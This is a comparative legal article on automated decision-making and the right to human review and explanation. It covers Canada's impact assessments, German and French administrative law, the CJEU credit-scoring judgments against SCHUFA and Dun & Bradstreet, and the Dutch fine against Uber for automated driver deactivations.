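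On 12 November 2025 the immigration department released an assessment of software for foreign students who want to extend their study permits, according to the Open Government Portal. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reported a raw score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69. On the current scale the raw score is 34 per cent of the maximum. The mitigation score is high enough for the deduction, which lowers the result to 29 per cent. The system is at Level II with or without the deduction.

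Extensions were taking 162 days on average, and the department wanted officers to spend less time on routine files. The software uses a decision tree, a series of fixed yes-or-no questions, to identify applicants who meet the program's requirements. It can approve an applicant's eligibility, but it cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal. An officer then checks every applicant for security or criminal concerns, makes the final decision, and can reverse the software's finding on eligibility. The department therefore involves humans more than Level II requires.

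To limit automation bias, the department does not show officers the software's rules or analysis. Dutch benefit officials also could not see why a model had picked out a file, with terrible results, but they were investigating people the model had marked as risky. Canadian officers are not given such a label. Officers who know that routine files pass automatically may still suspect that something is wrong with the rest. The department plans to compare the software's findings with human decisions and to check error rates across demographic groups, which could show whether this happens.

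### Who checks the departments

Each department scores its own systems, and nobody independent verifies the level. Button notes that the government's periodic reviews of the directive have identified this weakness, along with the lack of independent enforcement and the vagueness of "meaningful explanation". Departments have an incentive to score their systems below Level III, because a human must make every final decision at that level and above.

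The published results are hard for outsiders to compare. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one employment insurance system lists a raw score of 30 and Level I. The results for another, also meant to reduce a backlog of claims, list a score of 27 but the higher Level II. Both departments used older versions of the questionnaire, which may explain the difference, but a claimant could not easily tell from the two documents.

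An assessment that a department never publishes is a bigger problem. When the government compiled its first public register of AI systems in 2025, it had to draw on access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions as well as published assessments. A year earlier, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government, when the public portal held only about twenty assessments. Many of those tools needed no assessment because they did not make or support decisions about people, but the portal still gives a very incomplete picture of what the government automates.

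The directive is harder to enforce because it is an instruction from the Treasury Board to departments, not a statute. Mabkhout's *Directive*, a legal analysis that uses the directive as its main example, describes such instruments as important in guiding officials but not truly legally binding. The 2024 draft tried to strengthen internal supervision. Before launch, a senior official would have to approve a summary of how the system meets the requirements and send it to the secretariat, which would monitor departments and publish a yearly overview. Those steps should make missing assessments easier to notice, though the secretariat would still rely on what departments report.

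### Germany's line at discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, limits the automation of administrative acts, which are binding rulings on individual cases such as permits and fee notices. An office may issue one entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the office has neither discretion nor room for judgment. Most German states have a matching rule for their own offices.

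Discretion (*Ermessen*) means that the law lets the office choose what to do once the facts are established, usually by saying that the office "may" act. Room for judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) means that the courts largely respect the office's assessment at an earlier step, when it decides whether a legal condition is met. Examiners have such room when they grade an oral examination, because a judge cannot recreate the performance or compare it with other candidates' performances.

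Car registration may be automated because the office has no discretion to refuse an owner who meets the conditions, such as having insurance. The Road Traffic Act allows fully automated registration online. Software can check the owner's identity, insurance and any unpaid vehicle tax against official records, and then issue the registration.

A demolition order, by contrast, requires discretion. Under the building codes of the German states, an authority that finds a house built without a permit *may* order the owner to pull it down, but it must first consider whether the owner could still obtain a permit, whether a smaller alteration would be enough, and how severely the order would affect the people who live there. German courts treat a failure to exercise discretion as a legal error in itself. If software ordered demolition whenever its records showed a building without a permit, the order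 would be unlawful even if a careful official would have reached the same result.

The statute also protects people whose circumstances do not fit the form. An office that uses automation must consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automated procedure would not have found. Taxpayers can enter such facts in a designated field of the return, which sends the return to an official. In effect, they can request a human before the decision is made. Such a field would have helped a Robodebt recipient who wanted to explain that they had earned all of a year's income in its first six months.

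#### Why the line is hard to draw

Section 35a uses "discretion" as German administrative lawyers do, in a narrower sense than most people. Under the Trade Regulation Act, for example, an authority must ban someone from running a business if the facts show that the person is unreliable and the ban is necessary to protect the public or employees. Deciding whether a person is unreliable takes judgment, but the authority has no discretion because the ban is mandatory when these conditions are met. It also has no protected room for judgment, because the courts decide for themselves what "unreliable" means. A fully automated ban would therefore need only a law that allows automation.

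The opposite difficulty arises when the law gives an office discretion that it hardly uses. Ministries often issue internal guidelines for handling standard cases, and sometimes the facts leave only one lawful choice. Some lawyers argue that software could decide such cases because officials have nothing left to choose. But someone must first recognise that a case is standard, and officials must still be able to depart from the guidelines when it is not. The stricter reading of section 35a, under which the wording of the law determines whether there is discretion, seems safer because an office can apply it before building the software.

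The limit in section 35a does not cover tax assessments or social benefits, which account for a great many official decisions. Separate rules for these allow full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and they do not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. Parliament can create further exceptions by ordinary legislation. Section 35a also does not apply once an official takes part in the decision, even if that official nearly always accepts the software's recommendation. A Canadian department would still have to assess such a system.

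German citizens have a stronger remedy than Canadians who discover that a department skipped its assessment. Section 35a is binding law, so a person can challenge an automated act in an administrative court by arguing that no provision allowed it. This only helps people who know that no official was involved, and section 35a itself does not require the office to tell them.

### France's conditions for the algorithm

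Since 1978, French law had barred public bodies from basing decisions about people's conduct on an automated profile alone. In 2018, while adapting the law to the GDPR, Parliament allowed these bodies to make individual decisions solely by algorithm. A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which can review a statute before it takes effect, to strike the provision down. They argued that an administration using self-learning algorithms would hand over its power to set rules, and that nobody would know those rules in advance.

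The Council upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. It reasoned that the statute let an office only apply existing law to a person's situation, using rules and criteria it had defined beforehand. The Council then set out the conditions that make full automation acceptable.

- **Disclosure.** The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the office must explain the algorithm's main features to the person on request. If the office cannot disclose how the algorithm works because of a legally protected secret, it may not rely on that algorithm alone.
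- **Appeal.** The person must be able to ask the administration to reconsider, and the administration may not decide that appeal by algorithm alone. A court can review the decision as well, and can require the administration to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.
- **Sensitive data.** A fully automated decision may not use data on matters such as health, religion or ethnic origin.
- **Control.** The office must understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied in their case.

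The Council derived its best-known limit from the last condition. An office may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the office's control and approval. For example, a benefits office could not let a model decide claims alone if the model retrained itself every night on the latest fraud cases. A claimant refused on Tuesday might have been accepted on Monday, and no official could say which rule had changed.

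An office could still use machine learning under this limit if it trained, tested and approved a model, then left it unchanged until it approved the next version. It would also have to give each person a detailed explanation, which rules out many complex models in practice. Officials may use a self-revising model to support their decisions, because the limit applies only where the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision.

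Current French law contains these conditions and adds some detail. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if it does not mention the algorithm. On request, the office responsible must disclose how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, which criteria it applied to the person and with what weights, and what operations it carried out. These duties of notice and explanation also apply to decisions made only partly by algorithm. Public bodies with at least 50 staff must also publish the rules of the main algorithms they use for individual decisions.

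The guarantee on appeal is limited. An official must take part but may look at the algorithm's result again, and neither the statute nor the Council required the official to gather new evidence.

### University admissions

French universities have tested these rules more than any other public bodies. Until 2017 a national platform called Admission Post-Bac assigned school leavers to courses. When a non-selective course had too many applicants, software ranked them by criteria such as where they lived and how high they had listed the course, then drew lots to break ties. In 2017 the CNIL ordered the ministry to stop making these decisions by software alone and to tell applicants more about how it ranked them.

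The government replaced the platform with Parcoursup in 2018. At each university, a committee of teachers ranks the applicants for a course. The national software then makes offers in the order of that ranking, adjusted for quotas such as those for scholarship holders, and passes each declined place to the next person on the list. The government published the code of the national software. Many committees, however, receive far more applications than they can read closely, so they use their own programs to calculate a first ranking from school grades. Students call these programs "local algorithms".

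A committee might give mathematics three times the weight of French, let a spreadsheet rank 3,000 applicants, and read only the files near the cut-off. The weights would determine the result for most applicants. Legally, the committee has still made the decision, so the conditions for fully automated decisions do not apply. Parliament also exempted universities from the ordinary disclosure duties to keep the committees' deliberations secret. A university only had to tell applicants that they could ask for the criteria and the academic reasons behind its decision.

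The student union UNEF asked universities for their local algorithms. A court in Guadeloupe ordered one university to hand over its algorithm, but in June 2019 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reversed the order. It held that only applicants could obtain this information, and only about their own cases. As a result, nobody outside the universities could compare the weights that different universities used or look for bias against particular schools. In February 2020 the national audit office recommended that universities make the local algorithms public.

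UNEF then took the exemption to the Constitutional Council, which ruled in April 2020. The judges accepted that a committee could keep its deliberations secret while admissions were under way, and stressed that a university may not base its decision on an algorithm alone. But they found no good reason to deny everyone else any information afterwards. Each university must now publish a report, once admissions have closed, on the criteria it used and how far it relied on algorithms. It does not have to publish the program, and the report comes too late for that year's applicants to use when applying.

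## Credit scores before the European Court of Justice

French law treats a university committee as the decision-maker on admissions, even if a spreadsheet has ranked nearly all the applicants. Credit agencies have similarly argued that they only calculate a score and that the bank decides whether to lend. In two judgments, from 2023 and 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled when that argument fails and what an agency must then explain to the person it has scored.

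### From personal data to a refusal

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, collects financial data on individuals and sells assessments of them to banks, shops and other companies. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the data behind its scores include date of birth, gender, number of addresses, past payment defaults, recent credit applications, amount of credit in use and length of credit history. SCHUFA and the people who have sued it disagree about how much each type of data counts.

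The agency compares a person's record with those of people who had similar records in the past. In a hypothetical example, if 960 out of 1,000 such people paid their debts, a new applicant with the same characteristics would get a score of 96 per cent. The score describes the group, and the agency assumes that the applicant will behave as the group did. It cannot tell whether this applicant would be like the 40 who did not pay.

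The lender then chooses a cut-off. Suppose it earns €400 on a loan the borrower repays and loses €6,000 on one the borrower does not. If p is the probability of repayment, the lender breaks even when 400 × p = 6,000 × (1 − p), which gives p = 0.9375. It might therefore refuse anyone who scores below 94 per cent. An applicant who scores 86 per cent would very probably repay, but if the lender accepted 100 such applicants, it would earn €34,400 from the 86 who repaid and lose €84,000 on the 14 who did not.

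Besides loan decisions, credit scores influence the interest rate a borrower pays and whether an online shop lets a customer pay by invoice or demands the money in advance, according to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre. In Austria, the privacy group noyb helped more than 2,400 people obtain their data from the credit agency CRIF. The group's review, *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025), found that a bank, an energy company and a phone company were among the businesses that used the agency's data. Men received significantly lower scores than women, and people in cities lower scores than people in the countryside. The participants were volunteers, so they may not be typical of Austrians.

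### SCHUFA's defence and the Court's answer

The first case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said its business customers made the actual decisions.

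OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ took the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether an agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides about a contract.

The CJEU held that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the score plays a determining role in the granting of credit. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As for the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan "in almost all cases". According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the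 first time the Court had interpreted Article 22.

The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how German banks use scores and did not investigate the matter themselves. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out that the wording of the Wiesbaden court's question already suggested that the score was decisive. The CJEU therefore settled the legal consequences when a lender draws strongly on a score, and left later courts to find out whether a particular lender does.

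SCHUFA's defence that only the lender's refusal counted as a decision had some merit. An agency may not know how much the applicant wants to borrow or how much risk the lender will take, and one lender may accept a score that another rejects. But the judges saw that the defence would leave applicants with nobody who could explain their score. The agency would not have to explain it, and the lender might have to but usually could not, because it does not know how the agency calculated it. The agency's calculation would also fall outside the ban on solely automated decisions, although it largely determined the result.

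Since such a calculation now counts as a decision, the agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. German law allowed companies to use scores if the agency had calculated them from relevant data by a scientifically recognised method, and not from addresses alone. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the provision regulated how scores were used, not how they were calculated. An agency could also try the contract exception. It has no loan contract with the applicant, but the article refers to a contract with "a data controller", which might include the bank. The agency would still have to show that the automated score was necessary for that contract, a condition the European Commission has proposed to loosen.

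A lender or agency may still automate a credit decision if an exception applies and a person is available to review the result. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg therefore overstates the judgment when it says that a score may not be the only criterion for a contract and that fully automated short-term loans on the internet are probably unlawful.

### When a lender "draws strongly" on a score

The CJEU did not put a number on "strongly". In an invented example, three lenders each receive 10,000 applications, buy a score for every applicant and use a cut-off of 94 per cent. At each lender, 2,000 applicants fall below the cut-off, and staff may override the score in either direction.

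| | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers whom staff approve anyway | 20 of 2,000 (1%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 700 of 2,000 (35%) |
| Low scorers refused | 1,980 (99%) | 1,800 (90%) | 1,300 (65%) |
| High scorers refused for other reasons | 160 of 8,000 (2%) | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 1,200 of 8,000 (15%) |

Lender A clearly meets the test. A low score leads to a refusal in almost all cases, so the agency has made the decision even though the lender's staff can override it. Lender C probably does not meet it, because its staff approve about a third of the low scorers, and nearly half of the people they refuse had a good enough score. Income and existing debts therefore seem to matter about as much as the score. Lender B is the doubtful case, because it is unclear whether nine in ten counts as "almost all".

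Even these figures can mislead. Lender B's staff may have read every file carefully and refused 1,800 low scorers who also had low incomes, most of whom they would have refused without seeing a score. Lender C's staff may have refused many of their 1,300 low scorers because of the score alone. A lender could measure the score's influence by hiding it from staff in a sample of cases and comparing the results, but an applicant has no practical way to make the lender do so.

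German courts have had to decide without such figures. In March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg inferred that the score was clearly a determining criterion, based on companies' payments for it and on bank letters the claimant had submitted. It accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a decision. A month later, the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025) presumed that a company which pays an agency for scores relies on them heavily, unless there is evidence to the contrary. That inference is rather weak, because a company may pay for scores that it finds useful but does not rely on heavily.

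The Austrian agency KSV1870, by contrast, maintains that its probabilities do not significantly influence its customers' decisions, according to heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*. Several higher courts in Germany also required more proof from applicants than the Bayreuth court had. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, called this line of cases a "principle of ineffectiveness", a play on the EU principle of effectiveness, under which people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice.

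Three weeks later, on 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice used the principle of effectiveness to lower the burden of proof. An applicant now has to show only that the agency sent a score to a company, and that this company or an affiliated one made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time (Pfitzer, *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, 2026). The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless the agency casts doubt on this. The judges expressly rejected the stricter standards of six higher regional courts, reasoning that an applicant knows little about a bank's internal processes and that none of the three parties has all the information.

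The judges also considered the objection that banking law requires banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, which might suggest that they do not leave the decision to an agency. The court replied that one cannot tell from this duty how much weight banks give to the score in practice.

Under this presumption, even someone refused by Lender C would start with an advantage. The agency would need evidence, such as the override figures in the table, that the lender's staff decide on other grounds. It can ask for this evidence in its contracts. KSV1870 already makes its customers guarantee that they comply with data protection law and indemnify it if they do not, so a clause about how they use the scores would be a small addition.

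People who have not yet suffered a disadvantage gain much less from the ruling. SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", which it says it gives only to the person concerned. If that is true, the Federal Court of Justice sees no significant effect and therefore no right to an explanation of the score. Someone with a low base score who is planning to apply for a mortgage might have to apply and be turned down before SCHUFA owed them an explanation. Hubrig (2026) objects to this in the title of *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts").

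The same condition makes the ban hard to apply in advance. On the court's reading, the agency makes its decision when it calculates the score, but Article 22 covers that decision only if a lender later relies strongly on the score. To obey the law, an agency would have to assume that its customers do this, or find out whether they do.

### What counts as an explanation

In the second CJEU case, a mobile phone operator refused to give CK, an Austrian customer, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The agency later gave her information showing that she had very good credit.

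According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority had ordered the agency to explain its logic to CK, and in 2019 a court ruled in her favour, finding the agency's explanation inadequate. The agency had told her, among other things, that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declared that the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided no further information. CK went to court again, and the new court appointed an expert to determine what the agency should disclose.

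The expert asked the agency for CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. This settled the dispute among lawyers over whether the GDPR contains such a right. The court based the right on the duty in Article 15 to disclose the logic involved, reasoning that people cannot give their point of view on an automated decision, or contest it, without understanding the reasons for it. The agency must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a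 concise and easily understood form.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. An invented example shows why. Credit scorers often use logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability. A very simple version might be:

x = 2.0 + 0.1 × (years of credit history) − 0.4 × (moves in the past year) − 1.5 × (past defaults)

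score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An applicant with eight years of credit history, two recent moves and no defaults has x = 2.0 and a score of 88.1 per cent, below the cut-off of 94. Most people could not tell from the formula why the score was too low. Even the weight of −0.4 is hard to interpret, because the two moves lower the score by different amounts, the first from 94.3 to 91.7 per cent and the second from 91.7 to 88.1. A real model may have hundreds of factors.

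The judges suggested that the agency could take a simpler approach and tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Here it could say that without the two moves the score would have been 94.3 per cent, which is above the cut-off. An applicant who had moved only once, or not at all, would then know what to dispute.

Such explanations can also be true but useless. The same applicant would have reached 94.3 per cent with eight more years of credit history, with both moves still counted. An agency that mentioned only this would give the applicant nothing to contest and would hide the effect of the moves. It would have to choose comparisons that help the applicant contest the decision, since the right to do so is the reason for giving an explanation.

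#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that saying more would reveal a trade secret. Agencies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because a competitor could copy a good model. But if a company could decide for itself what to withhold, it could avoid giving any useful explanation.

The CJEU therefore took that decision away from the company. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains, a company that considers the information secret has to disclose it to the competent court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and determines how much the applicant may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU did not allow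 this, because a court or regulator has to weigh the interests in each case.

The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. It also partly solves CK's other problem, which was that she had good reason to think the agency's account was false but could not prove it. A court with access to the calculation can check the agency's explanation against it.

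### What regulators and courts have required

In Austria, the judgments helped a man whom the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft had rejected as a customer on the basis of an automated assessment by the credit agency KSV1870. He had to get his electricity elsewhere, and found out that the agency had miscalculated his score, which it has since raised. He complained in August 2024, represented by noyb.

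The Austrian regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), ruled on the complaint in September 2025. According to noyb (2025), it found the automated rating unlawful, reprimanded both companies for lacking transparency and ordered them to explain their decisions. It therefore held both the supplier and the agency responsible for the refusal, so neither could refer the man to the other.

The accompanying ban applies only to this one man. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, KSV1870 may no longer calculate and transmit scores about him for use in automated decisions unless he consents. Other customers could cite the same reasoning, but the order does not protect them. Consent may also be a poor safeguard for someone who needs electricity and expects every supplier to ask for a score.

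OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled on 19 November 2025, seven years after her complaint. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA had violated her right of access by not explaining which factors and weights had produced her score of 85.96 per cent. The court required the data protection authority, which had originally sided with SCHUFA, to make SCHUFA give her an individual explanation.

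The Federal Court of Justice gave more detail in October 2026. SCHUFA had sent one of the four claimants a letter with a table of every score it had sent out about him in the previous twelve months. The table rated each type of data on a scale from "++" down to "–". For enquiries from the same bank, his probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter contained no explanation for the difference.

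Pfitzer reports that such a table is not enough if a score was decisive for a contract. SCHUFA then has to explain the criteria behind its rating for each type of data and how it weighed the types against each other. It also has to address obvious puzzles, such as the widely differing scores for the same bank. The judges rejected SCHUFA's general claim that this would reveal a trade secret, but they did not require the formula or an account of every step.

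The court also found that a person cannot use this right to demand information about the scientific reliability of the scoring model. The claimant can therefore learn why he received a low score, but not how often people with that score pay their debts. This leaves the argument that the model itself is poor largely to regulators and to experts in court.

Formally, SCHUFA won all four cases. The court set aside the rulings against it because the higher regional court in Dresden had not examined whether the scores had harmed the claimants, and because two parts of the claims were too vague. In one of these parts, the claimants had asked for the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly". The Dresden court must now rehear the cases, and the claimants may reword their requests.

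Austrian law is also unsettled. In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court, ruling on a complaint from December 2018, found that a credit agency had not adequately explained its automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. But in June 2026 the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a different Federal Administrative Court ruling on an agency's duty to explain.

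SCHUFA has made this uncertainty its main political argument. In *BDSG-Novelle* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, the company complained that contradictory rulings on credit data were causing considerable legal uncertainty and called for a change to the Federal Data Protection Act. It has a point, because six higher regional courts applied a standard that the Federal Court of Justice then rejected. But a new German law could not simply restore the old position. Under the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, a national law that authorises automated scoring would still need the safeguards of Article 22, and it may not fix in advance the balance between the interests of agencies and individuals.

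SCHUFA has meanwhile been replacing its scoring model. The old one used more than 250 criteria to calculate six scores for different industries, according to Blasek (2025). The new one uses 12 factors, and PwC Legal reports that SCHUFA named explainability and transparency among its guiding principles. With so few factors, the model should be much easier to explain in the way the courts require. However, SCHUFA does not calculate a score for anyone with an unresolved payment default. If a lender refused everyone without a score, OQ's problem would arise again in a harder form, because the agency could say that it had not even calculated a score.

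## Uber's automatic deactivation of drivers

In the credit cases, SCHUFA said that the bank had made the decision, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Uber could not shift responsibility to another company in this way, because it ran the software that flagged drivers and employed the staff who, by its own account, checked the flags. The disputes over its drivers have therefore been about what those staff did, and whether anyone looked at some of the cases at all.

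### How drivers lost their accounts

Uber's drivers get their work through its app, so a driver whose account Uber deactivates earns nothing from the company until it reactivates the account. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's national regulators cooperate, reports that the software temporarily deactivated drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it closed the account permanently.

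Sterling reported in a Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that a driver had accepted without intending to complete them. Both can have innocent explanations, such as a closed road or a passenger's request to stop at a shop. Software that has data only on the route and the fare cannot always tell these cases from fraud.

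Uber disputes part of this account.

| Reason | What the regulator says the software did | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Deactivated the account temporarily | Such suspensions were usually brief, and a human reviewed the case before any permanent deactivation |
| Low ratings | Deactivated the account temporarily | Its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a suspension |
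| Ratings that stayed low | Deactivated the account permanently | It never automated permanent deactivations |

*Uber judgment*, a summary of the later court case by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out the longer procedure that Uber described for permanent deactivations over fraud. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud and sent its results to a risk team. Two members of the team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they were to consider other facts and circumstances besides the software's information. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, both had to agree before Uber closed an account, so in theory either could prevent the closure by disagreeing.

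### Why the drivers first lost in court

Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to challenge the closure of their accounts. In March 2021 the district court accepted Uber's description of the risk team without testing it, because the drivers had not contested it and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven.

Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that because people had supposedly made the decisions, the drivers could not rely on Article 22 of the GDPR or on the right to learn the logic behind a solely automated decision. The three lawyers considered the case clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions.

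But a driver in Britain can hardly know what employees in another country do with a file, and so would struggle to contest it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice later lowered the burden of proof for credit applicants because they face the same problem.

In a separate case that spring, the Amsterdam district court ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver. The drivers had argued that mistaken information from Uber's technology led it to accuse them of fraud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate drivers wrongly accused of fraudulent activity* (2021). Uber had not appeared in court, so the judges ruled by default without hearing its account of the reviewers. Neither ruling is therefore much evidence of how well the reviews worked.

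### What the appeal court wanted to see

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers. It had little doubt that the decisions affected them significantly. *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that supported the drivers, quotes the court's reasons. The drivers could no longer earn through the app or recoup their investment in the work. An accusation of fraud could also endanger a driver's taxi licence, and Uber had written to one driver that it might notify the police in certain circumstances. The decisions also had a legal effect, because Uber had ended the drivers' contracts.

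The harder question was whether people had taken a real part. Uber said that its risk team, based in Kraków, had investigated every case manually. The court held that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", for several reasons:

- Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions.
- It did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge they had.
- Nothing showed that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to tell their side.
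- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and then decided on the basis of the conversation. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, mentions this gap.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account. The court considered the interview enough to make real human involvement plausible.

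The judges found only that Uber had not proved its claim about how the Kraków team worked. The reviewers may have read every file carefully, but a company that relies on their work has to be able to show that they did. Uber could have produced figures for how many flags the team received and rejected, along with some anonymised case notes.

An interview with the driver is useful but imperfect evidence that a human made the decision. It gives the reviewer information that the software lacks, such as the reason for a detour. But an employee could hold the interview as a formality after deciding to close the account. Another employee might reject the software's flag without calling the driver, after finding a road closure on the map. The GDPR lists the chance to express one's point of view as a safeguard for people already subject to an automated decision, whereas the Amsterdam court treated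 it as a sign of whether a human had made the decision.

#### What Uber then had to explain

Because the three decisions were solely automated, the drivers had a right to meaningful information about them. Uber replied that its methods of detecting fraud were a trade secret, and that drivers could use the information to evade detection. This concern is reasonable for exact thresholds, since a driver who knew that the software tolerated detours of up to 10 per cent could add 9 per cent to every trip. But Uber had refused to give any meaningful information, and the court found that it had not justified a complete refusal.

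Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time"), analysed how much the court required companies to disclose in its three rulings of that day. Companies have to disclose the factors they considered and the weight of each at an aggregated level, in enough detail for a person to understand the reasons for the decision, but they can keep some details secret. Uber did not comply in time, and in October 2023 a court found that it owed €584,000 in penalties, according to an update to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

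Metikoš criticised the Amsterdam court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. The wording of the GDPR also allows a broader reading, and in 2020 the Austrian regulator granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was only partly automated. Under the court's reading, a company that adds enough human involvement to avoid the ban on solely automated decisions also avoids the duty to explain its software. A driver may need the explanation just as much then, because even a careful reviewer can start from a case the software flagged by mistake.

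### Pay and the allocation of rides

The other two rulings of 4 April 2023 dealt with much smaller individual decisions. One concerned Uber's systems for setting fares and matching drivers with passengers. The second concerned Ola, a competing ride-hailing company that gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile and used both in allocating work.

In 2021 the district court had found that most of these systems did not affect drivers significantly enough. It made an exception for Ola's system of automatically deducting money from a driver's pay when it classed a ride as invalid, and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a European court had recognised a right to such an explanation under the GDPR.

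The appeal court went further, reasoning that Uber's pricing decisions have to be considered together because the system applies to every passenger a driver carries. If the system offers one driver €1 less per ride than another, the loss on a single ride is not a significant effect, but at 15 rides a day, five days a week and 48 weeks a year, it adds up to €3,600. Uber therefore had to explain how it uses drivers' data and profiles to set pay, and both companies had to explain how they allocate work.

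Without this reasoning, companies in ride-hailing and other industries could avoid Article 22 by dividing one large decision into thousands of small ones. But the reasoning also makes the threshold less certain, because a platform can tell in advance that closing an account is significant, but may not know how many small differences in pay are significant together.

### The complaint from France

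The second legal route began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint, which the organisation supplemented in 2021, mainly concerned the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and its automated deactivations.

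Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases. The Dutch authority therefore took over the case and cooperated with its French counterpart. It handled the issues separately, fining Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers.

The decision on deactivations is dated 17 August 2026, and the authority announced it four days later. It fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the ban on fully automated decisions and for not telling drivers enough about them. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both kinds of deactivation for low ratings. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. The European Data Protection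 Board says Uber has since stopped the violations.

This finding differs from the one in the lawsuit. The Court of Appeal examined permanent deactivations for fraud, for which Uber could point to two reviewers. The regulator concluded that no person had been involved in the cases before it, so it did not have to judge the quality of a review.

### The size of the fine and Uber's defence

For this kind of violation, the GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a large company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, according to PPC Land, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion. The fine is 1.85 per cent of turnover, a little under half of the maximum. Sterling calls it the second-largest yet under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023.

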